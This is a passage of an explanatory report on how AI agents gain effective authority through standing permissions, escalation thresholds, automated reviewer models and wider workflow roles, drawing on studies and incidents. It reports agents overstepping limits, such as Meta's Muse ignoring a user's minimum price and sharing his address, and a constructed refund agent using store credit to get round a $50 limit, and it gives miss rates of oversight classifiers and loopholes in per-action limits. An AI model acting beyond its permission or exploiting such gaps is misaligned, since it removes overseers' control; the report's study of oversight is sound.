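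Robb at first said he had never approved sharing the address, and added the detail about "Allow Always" after going through the records with Meta's team. SMARTmania reports that Meta's review found no breach of the privacy rules that had been set, and that Robb said the company had promised to explain the permission's scope more clearly. Meta's finding is compatible with Robb's complaint, because Sentinel could have enforced the permission correctly while Robb misunderstood what it allowed.

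More precise permissions could have treated answering questions about a keyboard, agreeing to sell it, and giving out an address as three separate actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, similarly recommends that systems distinguish what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keep that boundary when the agent changes its plan.

After the failed sale, Robb told Muse not to agree to any pickup without his explicit confirmation, according to Daily Pakistan. He later disconnected it from most of his apps. Disconnecting it was more dependable than the instruction, since Muse had already ignored his minimum price.

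When Meta opened Muse to adults in the UK, it said users can let Muse read their email without letting it send any. Muse shows users what it is about to do before it sends an email or buys something, and users must approve every purchase. For other tasks, they can choose whether Muse may act without asking and how long the permission lasts. Muse also keeps a record of every permission they have approved.

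An expiry date would limit how long a mistake like Robb's could go on, but it wouldn't limit what happens on the first evening. The guarantee for purchases doesn't mention sales, even though accepting an offer can commit a user as much as making one. Meta also promises that each approval covers only what the user agreed to. That doesn't settle a case like this one, where the software interpreted the user's approval differently than he did.

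### How people answer when an assistant asks for data

Robb's choice was common, judging by an experiment that Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran before Muse existed and reported in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They recruited 205 American adults online and removed two for invalid answers. According to *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the data, participants imagined training a personal assistant called MIRA in 2049.

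Each participant answered 20 permission questions. A typical question described a task, such as planning a trip, and the data an app would receive. Participants could choose to always share, share this time, refuse this time or never share. In five questions, the researchers included data the task didn't need. Every question carried a warning that the assistant or its tools might ask for too much.

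In total, 95.1% of participants chose "always share" at least once. The paper also gives a figure of 82.8%, which matches its count for the questions in which the assistant asked only for necessary data. On average, participants chose "always share" in 55.6% of decisions about entertainment, 22.2% of those about finance and 33.8% across all subjects. These three averages are percentages of decisions, not of participants.

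Only 3% of participants never shared unneeded data, and 90% shared it on at least 15.4% of requests. Confusion explains part of this. Participants shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they wrongly thought it was necessary, but still shared it about 38% of the time when they correctly judged it unnecessary.

Some of this oversharing would rarely hurt anyone. Participants shared the name of a work chat group in 89% of the cases where the task didn't need it. They were much more careful with their social security numbers, which they withheld 46% of the time even when the task required them. The experiment began with questions about privacy to make people more cautious, but participants were imagining an assistant in 2049 and had no real data at stake. The study is therefore good evidence that people struggle to match permissions to tasks, but weaker evidence of how often they would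 make such mistakes with their own bank account.

### Fewer prompts or narrower permissions

There is a good case for broad permissions. An agent that stops to ask about every file can't finish a long task while its user sleeps, and Wu and colleagues argue that constant interruptions defeat the purpose of automation. Frequent prompts may not protect users either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that tired users get less protection from each additional prompt. In a user study by Li and colleagues, only three of the 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. If users approve everything anyway, replacing the prompts with a standing permission spares them many interruptions with little loss of safety.

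Li and colleagues accept that people hate permission prompts, but they blame the choices the prompts offer. Their system, ConLeash, sits between the agent and its tools and describes every call by where its input comes from, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is and what the call does. It lets a call run if an earlier approval covers all four. If not, it offers the user a choice of broader or narrower permissions, such as searching only this file or anything in the sales folder. Users can also set firm rules in plain language, such as that no file from outside the project may go to an external recipient. ConLeash tracks sensitive data across steps, so compressing a file before emailing it doesn't get around such a rule.

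The researchers tested it on 50 recorded work sessions from six developers, with 1,435 tool calls. They judged that 291 of these calls went beyond what the user had approved.

| Method | Calls flagged, out of 291 that exceeded earlier approval |
|---|---|
| "Always Allow" for a tool | 0 |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 6 |
| ConLeash | 278 |

The comparison favours ConLeash, because the researchers labelled the calls using the same definition of a boundary that they had built it to enforce. Auto mode instead looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves. The user may also have been fine with many of the 291 calls, which make up a fifth of all calls in ordinary work. ConLeash would have flagged five or six per session. Still, the zero in the first row follows from the design of "Always Allow", which ignores a call's inputs and so can't detect a change in them.

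In the user study, participants chose some form of "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting permission available covered the whole tool. They granted lasting permission more readily when it covered less, and ConLeash could then run 41.9% of calls without asking. The exact numbers are uncertain because the study had only 16 participants, recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn. ConLeash also uses a language model to describe each call, which took almost five seconds per call in the tests and sometimes produced a wrong description.

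Wu and colleagues try to avoid permission prompts by predicting what each user would decide. Their system matched participants' answers 85.1% of the time, so it would get roughly one decision in seven wrong. That error rate might be acceptable for film recommendations but not for passport scans. ConLeash asks the user before it widens a permission, so it seems better for actions that are hard to undo. A broad permission may be sensible for a programming agent in a sealed test environment.

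### Giving the refund agent store credit

In the constructed example, the shop's staff also issue 2,000 store credits a month, averaging $40 each, to customers who had a late delivery or poor service. To save time, the shop gives its refund agent a tool for issuing these credits, with standing permission to use it.

| Constructed example | Decisions per month, before | Value, before | Decisions per month, after | Value, after |
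|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds up to $50 | 6,000 | $150,000 | 6,000 | $150,000 |
| Store credits | 0 | $0 | 2,000 | $80,000 |
| Total decided by the agent | 6,000 | $150,000 | 8,000 | $230,000 |

The agent makes a third more decisions and controls 53% more money. A manager who approved the tool based on past use would expect it to issue about $80,000 a month, or $960,000 a year.

But the $50 limit applies only to the refund tool. Suppose the credit tool accepts any amount, and a customer asks for $400 back for a faulty chair. The harness would stop a $400 refund and pass the case to staff, but the agent can offer $400 in store credit without human review. The 4,000 monthly requests above $50 are worth $1,020,000, and the agent can now settle any of them this way if the customer accepts credit. It may do so only to resolve complaints quickly with the one tool that still works, without intending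 to evade the limit.

The shop could ask staff to approve each credit, but that would bring back 2,000 interruptions a month. A narrower standing permission would work better. It would cover up to $50 per order, counting refunds and credits together, and expire after three months. The service that issues the credits should enforce the limit too, in case someone changes the harness. Staff would still handle some of the 2,000 credits, because $40 is only the average and the larger ones would exceed the limit.

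## Changed escalation thresholds

A company can also let its agent decide more without connecting new tools, by changing when the agent has to ask for approval. The change may be to a single number in a settings file, and the agent's list of permissions looks the same afterwards.

### Kinds of threshold

Most escalation thresholds depend on one or more of the following.

- **Amount.** The refund agent in the constructed example asks staff about anything above $50.
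- **Risk class.** The harness sorts actions by type, so a programming agent might read files freely but need approval to delete them.
- **Confidence.** The agent hands over a case when it puts its own chance of being right below a set level.
- **Irreversibility.** The agent asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, because nobody can easily undo these.
- **Count of refusals.** An automated reviewer turns down actions one at a time, and a person gets involved only after several refusals.

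*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent escalates if its chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. Any one condition is enough, so relaxing one may change nothing. If a shop classed card refunds as irreversible, this rule would send every refund to staff, whatever the dollar limit. If someone later moved refunds out of that class, the dollar limit would help determine which refunds went to staff.

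### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an agent is about to act. Let p be the probability that the action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, r the probability that a reviewer catches a wrong action, and c the cost of one review.

- Without a review, the expected cost is pL.
- With a review, it is c + p(1 − r)L, because the company pays for the review and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses.

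The review is worthwhile if c + p(1 − r)L is less than pL, which simplifies to **prL > c**, so the cut-off is a loss of c/(pr). Suppose the hypothetical refund agent is wrong 2% of the time (p = 0.02), a review costs $4 of staff time (c = 4) and the staff catch every error (r = 1). The cut-off is then 4/(0.02 × 1) = $200. The shop should have staff check refunds above $200 and let the agent pay smaller ones.

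*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for a perfect reviewer but expresses it as a confidence threshold. The agent should escalate when its probability of being right is below 1 − c/L, which is 98% for a $200 refund. Setting this threshold means solving for p with L fixed, the reverse of setting an amount threshold.

If the staff catch only half the errors, the cut-off doubles to $400, so under this rule the shop reviews fewer refunds when its reviewers are worse. On a $300 refund, the expected loss is $6, and a reviewer who catches half the errors saves the shop an average of $3 at a cost of $4. Without the review, the shop still loses an average of $6. The rule treats r as fixed, but the shop could raise it by spending money on better reviews. At $400, going from r = 0.5 to r = 1 would prevent another $4 of losses per case, so it would be worth paying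 up to $4 more for each review. The shop could also make the agent more accurate, or not let it pay large refunds at all.

Sometimes the reviewer redoes the work instead of checking it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a junior AI agent that can pass its task to a senior one. Once the junior has finished the work, it should escalate if (q − b)L > γ, where q is the senior's chance of being right, b is the junior's, L is the possible loss and γ is the cost of escalating. If the senior is no more reliable than the junior, the junior should not escalate, however large the possible loss. If a reviewer only catches errors, any chance r of catching one above zero justifies a review when enough is at stake.

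The simple rule also leaves out the cost of reviewers stopping correct actions. If staff wrongly refuse a fraction f of correct refunds, and each mistake costs the shop d in lost goodwill, the condition becomes prL > c + (1 − p)fd. With f = 5% and d = $20, the cut-off for an otherwise perfect reviewer rises from $200 to about $249. This term can matter even when f is small, because 98% of refunds are correct.

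### Raising the refund limit

The constructed shop now considers raising its $50 limit.

| Limit (constructed example) | Requests the agent decides | Share of requests | Share of the money | Requests left for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 6,000 | 60% | 12.8% | 4,000 |
| $200 | 9,000 | 90% | 38.5% | 1,000 |
| $1,000 | 9,800 | 98% | 65.8% | 200 |

Raising the escalation threshold from $200 to $1,000 adds only eight percentage points to the share of cases the agent decides, but those cases account for 27% of the money.

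The next table applies the cost rule to each group of requests, again with a 2% error rate and $4 per review.

| Refund size (constructed example) | Cost of reviewing all | Loss prevented if r = 1 | Loss prevented if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 to $200 | $12,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| $200 to $1,000 | $3,200 | $6,400 | $3,200 |
| Above $1,000 | $800 | $8,000 | $4,000 |

The shop spends $12,000 a month reviewing refunds between $50 and $200, which would prevent only $6,000 of wrong refunds even if reviewers caught every error, so it has a good reason to raise the limit to $200. Whether it should raise the limit to $1,000 depends on how many errors reviewers catch. Reviews of refunds between $200 and $1,000 save twice what they cost if reviewers catch every error, but only break even if they catch half.

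These results assume that the error rate stays at 2% for every refund size and limit, which is doubtful. Dishonest customers have more to gain from a large refund, and once they learn that the shop pays $195 without a check, they may ask for that amount more often. If the error rate between $50 and $200 rose above 4%, reviewing those refunds would save more than it cost, at least if reviewers made no mistakes. A month of clean results at the old limit can't show whether errors will rise under the new one, because customers had no reason yet to ask for refunds just below it.

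L is also unusually easy to estimate for refunds, because a wrong $150 refund costs about $150. Nobody can estimate L that precisely for sending someone's home address to a stranger, and if a company sets L too low, the rule will lead it to stop checking.

### Limits on one action and limits on the total

Like the $50 limit, a $200 limit on each refund doesn't cap the total. If an honest customer returns a $1,000 set of furniture piece by piece, the agent can pay five refunds of $200 without staff seeing any of them.

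The shop could set a second limit on the total per order, per customer or per day. The harness has to track earlier payments to enforce it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) points out that ordinary authorization software checks each request separately, so it can't detect a series of permitted actions that together do something forbidden. Tallam proposes keeping a record of the session and checking each new action against it. An agent that has read confidential material could then lose the right to send messages outside the company for the rest of that session.

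Approval rules can also fail when they name an action rather than the effect that matters. The hypothetical shop's refund limit, for example, didn't cover store credit. Tallam proposes attaching the approval to the underlying power, so that any action that uses that power triggers a review. The shop's rule would then cover store credit, replacement items and price adjustments as well as refunds.

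Someone then has to list each tool's effects and keep the list up to date. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested a language model that sorted tools into categories such as spending and deleting. When the researcher simulated a ban on each category in turn, the system failed to block 14% of the tools in the banned category and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Such a model would help a shop draw up its list, but a person should check the result.

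Tracking effects is harder when the agent handles data instead of money. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The tool is permitted and the recipient is approved, but the file contains the raw invoices. The paper's software records which data went into each file and can block an action whose combined effect breaks the user's original instruction. In 120 simulated attacks on one agent, it cut unauthorised effects from 52 to 6, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. But the software needs complete records. When some were missing and it blocked every uncertain case, the agent finished only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks.

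### Thresholds that depend on the agent's confidence

A confidence threshold works only if the agent can accurately estimate how likely it is to be wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight models from four families. Each model made a prediction, such as whether a lender would approve a loan or a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. The researchers told the models how accurate such predictions usually were, and estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

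The estimated escalation threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Two other models escalated so readily that their estimates exceeded 100%. Developers have since replaced many of these models, and the numbers for newer ones will differ. But a company that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would have let its agent act on much less certain predictions, without changing any rule about when to escalate.

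The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. They were right 75% to 80% of the time on average, but their implied estimates ranged from 76% to 97%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's overall estimate was almost exactly right, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on spotting toxic comments.

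Some models made better escalation decisions when told how much worse a wrong answer was than an escalation. In one test, a wrong answer counted four times as heavily as an escalation, so a model should have escalated whenever its accuracy was below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62.0% of the time when the researchers didn't mention this ratio, 63.9% when they stated it, and 78.8% when it could also reason at length first. After training on worked examples, it was right almost every time. It had learned the calculation but still needed the researchers to tell it how accurate its predictions were. When they stopped, it made up a figure, and its score fell to about 84%.

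When the stakes are high, a company is safer with a limit that the harness enforces, such as a maximum amount. The company can estimate p from past cases that people have checked, instead of asking the agent.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Security researchers call it approval fatigue when people face so many prompts that they stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 user reports at least partly to failures in the user's review. In 80 of them, the agent acted on automatic approval, often because the user was tired of answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. People write such reports when something has gone wrong, so the reports show how review fails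 but not how often.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous permission prompts in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. That decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main explanation, since roughly five in six testers did not refuse the command even early in a session. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them more careless than they would be at work.

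Reviewers did much better in other studies. In the permission-policy study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of errands. Those who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond what they had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers judged requests like the one about the invoices. They approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, but 24.2% when the screen also showed the user's original instruction, the relevant history and the combined consequence.

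The last column below puts these catch rates into the cost rule, with the constructed shop's 2% error rate and $4 review.

| Reviewers and what they saw | Errors caught (r) | Cut-off in the constructed shop |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, consequence stated | 75.8% | $264 |
| Non-programmers, each action described in plain language | 59.6% | $336 |
| Volunteers, ordinary prompt | 45.0% | $444 |
| Paid testers, coding prompts | 13.6% | $1,471 |
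| Paid testers after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | $4,000 |

The cut-off varies fifteenfold, so a company that guesses r can easily set its limit in the wrong place. Much of the variation probably comes from differences in how often something was wrong. Half of the volunteers' requests were malicious, and 7 of the 18 actions in the day of errands went too far, while the testers faced one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones. The shop is closer to the testers' situation, since only one refund in fifty is wrong.

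The median decision took 33.2 seconds with the better screen, compared with 16.3 seconds with the ordinary prompt. If the shop's review cost doubled in the same way, the better screen would be worth using only for refunds above roughly $670. Volunteers using it also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 85.8% instead of 91.7%. Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. When Hossain and colleagues compared their screen with a plain chronological log of the same facts, the rate of unsafe approvals was about 8 percentage points lower with their screen, but with only 20 people per group, the true difference could be zero.

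If reviewers tire, a company can make its agent less safe by escalating more actions to them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 cases, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. The simulation used 125 actions by programming agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. When the reviewer saw all of them, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. The lowest share was 42%, with 64% of actions escalated. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, so the result shows only that a company could escalate too much if people tire in roughly that way.

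The volume of cases matters for the same reason. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises stating the expected number of cases people will have to handle alongside any threshold given as a percentage. The hypothetical shop's $1,000 limit leaves staff 2% of requests, or 200 a month. If the shop grew tenfold, the same limit would leave them 2,000, and they might read each one less carefully.

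Sending people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In the permission-policy study, one group first set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: allow, ask or never. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then faced an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked about every action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in the rule-setting group, people had approved 133 at a prompt. The comparison is imperfect because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts, but the rule-setting group had a higher approval rate for each of the seven overreaching actions. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

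Asking people about things they care about may help more. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts, but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval before it starts. Some of those rejections surely reflect a preference for a different approach rather than concern about danger, but they suggest that people read the plans.

### Whether experienced users still supervise

In a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic examined how people supervise an agent differently as they get used to it. It sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which has thousands of business customers, but it could only see each call in isolation. It also studied whole sessions from Claude Code, though nearly all of these involve software. Claude classified the interactions because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

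People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

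On one reading, people lose control gradually, as approving becomes a habit and then a nuisance that they switch off. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* suggests this in its title, although the newsletter says the evidence is more nuanced than a claim that nobody reviews anything. On this reading, the fall in interventions at Anthropic is a warning sign, and the agent has acquired what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. The agent's better results don't refute this, since a person who stops checking misses some of its failures.

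Anthropic's preferred explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this, as does programmers' ability to test finished code before releasing it. The company concludes that regulators should look at whether people are in a position to intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action.

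The interruption figures are weaker evidence of safety than they first appear. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason, the largest group, 32%, was users supplying missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% was users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The two trends are also separate averages, so they don't show that the people who stopped approving are the ones who now interrupt.

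An interruption also comes after the agent has started to act. Someone watching a 40-minute session can stop the agent from going in the wrong direction, but probably can't stop a deletion that takes a second. So on either reading, the agent's effective authority over single actions has grown, because it carries them out before anyone examines them. The two sides disagree about how much of the resulting damage people notice in time to repair. Settling that would require counting the errors that users missed, and the study counted only interventions.

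The study covers only one company's models, between late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for approval by default during that period, so part of the shift may come from users adjusting the product to their taste. Software is also easier to check than most work, and Anthropic expects a slower or different shift in fields where checking the result takes as much expertise as producing it.

In the customer data, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. In Claude Code, the agent partly compensates by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although it may not ask at the right moments.

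### Approval by a second model

Companies can also have a model, instead of the user, review an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a preview on 24 March of a mode in which a second model, the classifier, decides on permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users had been accepting 93% of permission prompts, and that some had switched prompts off altogether. The company released auto mode to all users in July and made it the default a month later.

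1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
2. For most other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, the classifier gives a quick yes or no. Anthropic tells it to block when in doubt.
3. If the quick check blocks an action, the classifier reasons about it at length and makes the final decision.
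4. The agent receives the reason for a refusal and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the harness stops the agent and returns the decision to a person. If no person is available because the agent is running unattended, the harness ends the run.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

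The second check greatly reduces needless refusals at the price of more misses.

| Share of actions | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Without the slower check, the classifier would have blocked 850 of the 10,000 harmless actions instead of 40, and users would probably have turned it off. The 17% is about nine of the 52 overreaching actions, a sample small enough that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls the classifier a large improvement for people who had switched prompts off, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully check every action. It recommends careful human review for important infrastructure.

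The later experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that few people belong to the careful group. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped six that it had allowed. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less reliable because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

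Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation that it can withstand deliberate attacks. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier missed 12% of artificial attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

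OpenAI released a similar system for Codex in April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Codex carried out 9,280 of them in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it needs no approval. The other 720 would each have needed a person's approval, but the reviewing model approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three. It therefore interrupted people about 200 times less often than it would have without the reviewer. In tests with artificial examples, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of overreaching actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer offers no guarantees and does not review what the agent does inside the sandbox.

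The reviewing model approves 99% of requests, a higher rate than Claude Code's users. So approving 93% or 97% of prompts doesn't prove that people are careless, since nearly all the requests may be harmless. The test with the planted commands is much better evidence of whether people are careless.

The two products also differ in when they bring back a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a limit for Codex of three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, within a single turn. Claude Code's limit of 20 is a running total. If its classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session would reach 20 refusals after about 5,000 harmless actions. Codex's limit depends on how frequent refusals are, so a long, uneventful session won't trigger it, but an agent that oversteps occasionally over many hours could also stay below it indefinitely.

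OpenAI describes its system as a change of reviewer, not a grant of permission. This is accurate because the sandbox and the agent's recorded rights stay the same. But the agent's effective authority expands, as Chen and colleagues showed with their counts for Codex.

An automated reviewer also changes when human review is worth its cost. Suppose the constructed shop adds one that catches 89% of wrong refunds at negligible cost. The error rate among the refunds that pass falls from 2% to 0.22%. If staff caught every remaining error, it would be worth having them review refunds above about $1,800. But the remaining errors may be hard for people to catch too. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode had allowed, or about 5%. At that rate, the cut-off would rise to around $35,000, and the shop would have no refunds large enough for staff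 to review.

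## Wider roles in a workflow

An agent can also gain authority when its owner gives it a different step in a process without changing its tools or escalation thresholds. The refund agent in the constructed example might gather records for staff one month and tell them what to decide the next. It reads the same databases in both months, and every refund above $50 still goes to a person.

### From informing to setting the rules

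The table lists six workflow roles, using the constructed shop's requests above $50.

| Role | What the agent does (constructed example) | What people stop doing |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Finds the order, the delivery record and the customer's earlier claims | Searching the records |
| Drafting | Writes up the case and a reply for staff to edit | Putting the case into their own words |
| Recommending | Advises staff to pay, pay part or refuse | Working out an answer before they see one |
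| Approving | Gives the second signature on a refund that a clerk has proposed | Checking a colleague's decision |
| Carrying out | Pays once the signatures are complete | Entering the payment, and noticing a wrong name or amount |
| Setting rules for others | Writes the criteria that clerks and other agents apply | Deciding what counts as a valid claim |

If the agent can already read records, write in the case file and pay refunds, none of these moves requires a new tool. The order is only rough, because an agent that pays whatever two people have signed has less discretion than one that recommends, and an agent that both recommends and pays has more than either.

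Even an agent that only informs people can cause damage. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, and one kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon said only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had acted on inaccurate advice. If so, the AI affected the website only through the engineer who trusted it. How much AI contributed overall is less clear. Fortune, citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal Amazon document at first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer run of incidents, but someone later deleted the reference.

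When an agent moves from informing to recommending, people may no longer see the doubts behind its answer. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls this loss "qualification attrition". In Hill's example, an analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the result. Nobody has made an obvious mistake, but the executive may never learn of an assumption the whole case depends on. Hill gives no data for this theory, but the same thing could easily happen in the constructed shop. The carrier's record reads "left at door, no signature", but the agent shortens this to "delivered" in its notes and recommends refusing the refund. A clerk who reads only the recommendation has no reason to suspect theft.

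An agent that sets rules can affect many cases at once. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent at Amazon Web Services (AWS) that investigates alarms from the servers behind Kiro, AWS's programming agent. After an unfamiliar incident, the agent drafts or amends a playbook, a set of written instructions for one kind of situation. Engineers review the drafts, and later sessions follow them. The library holds 107 playbooks. The software also saves each correction an engineer makes and inserts it into every future session.

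This spreads errors as efficiently as improvements. Somarouthu reports that the software for capturing lessons once accepted whatever text was pending. In the hypothetical shop, suppose a tenth of the 10,000 monthly requests concern late parcels. If the agent writes one sentence about how late a parcel must be for the customer to get a refund, that sentence affects 1,000 customers a month. The manager who reviews it sees only a line of text, which may look harmless.

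### Signing the refund agent's recommendations

Suppose the constructed agent now writes a recommendation for each of the 4,000 escalated requests, and staff sign 70% of them without examining the case. In practice, the agent approves those 2,800 requests, although its official role is only to recommend.

If 2% of the 4,000 recommendations are wrong, the agent makes 80 mistakes a month. Staff who examine a random 1,200 will see about 24 of them. Even if they catch all 24, they sign the other 56.

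The shop could use the same number of reviews much better if staff examined all 1,000 requests above $200 and a random 200 of the 3,000 smaller ones. They would still sign 2,800 requests unread, but the share of refund money that the agent effectively decides would fall from about 74% to 37%. The random sample would also be the shop's only evidence of how often the agent is wrong about requests that staff otherwise skip. One month's sample would contain only about four mistakes, so the shop would need to combine several months to get a reliable error rate.

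### How far software teams have let AI in

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews conducted in March and April 2026 with 18 senior practitioners about how they use AI to build software. The interviewees worked in fields including telecoms, defence, banking, aviation and government. The roles they gave AI varied widely, often within a single organisation.

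| Organisation | What AI does | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| National digital platform | Takes part in writing requirements, code and tests, and in analysing legal documents | Mostly oversight |
| Educational technology firm | Writes code and reviews code from other models | Architecture |
| Firm that modernises old software | Works out how old systems function and helps to replace them | High-stakes architectural decisions |
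| Driver-assistance software for cars | Reworks modules and, to a moderate extent, builds components | Most system-level architecture |

People kept the most control over architecture, the overall structure of a system. Some safety-critical organisations let AI do no more than complete code inside components that people had designed. People normally reviewed AI output before it was used, though many interviewees expected people to move towards monitoring and step in only for exceptions.

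The researchers chose interviewees for variety, partly through their own professional contacts, so the study shows the range of arrangements but not how common each one is. At the national platform, roles widened before anyone had set rules for them. About 94% of development staff there used AI every day while the organisation was still writing its policies.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help.

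| Research tasks at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks that take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rate also depended on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

These figures measure how much work agents complete, not how much authority they have. A researcher may make every important choice before handing over a task that the agent then completes alone. An agent may have permission to start an expensive launch even if most of its launches fail. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) includes OpenAI's caution that the rise may also partly reflect researchers choosing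 different tasks to delegate. OpenAI's earlier post under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), stated that people still set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy a system. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Researchers' accounts of where their ideas came from are better evidence that Codex's role is changing. Those who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Infobae reports that some of them developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another came up with the main idea, but it started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Codex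 had already been carrying out research tasks, and now it also influenced what researchers chose to build. These are a few people's recollections, and colleagues in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

### Separation of duties

Many organisations divide a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone, which is called separation of duties. In a bank, one employee, the maker, enters a payment, and another, the checker, approves it. This catches mistakes because a second person looks at the payment, and it deters fraud because a thief needs an accomplice.

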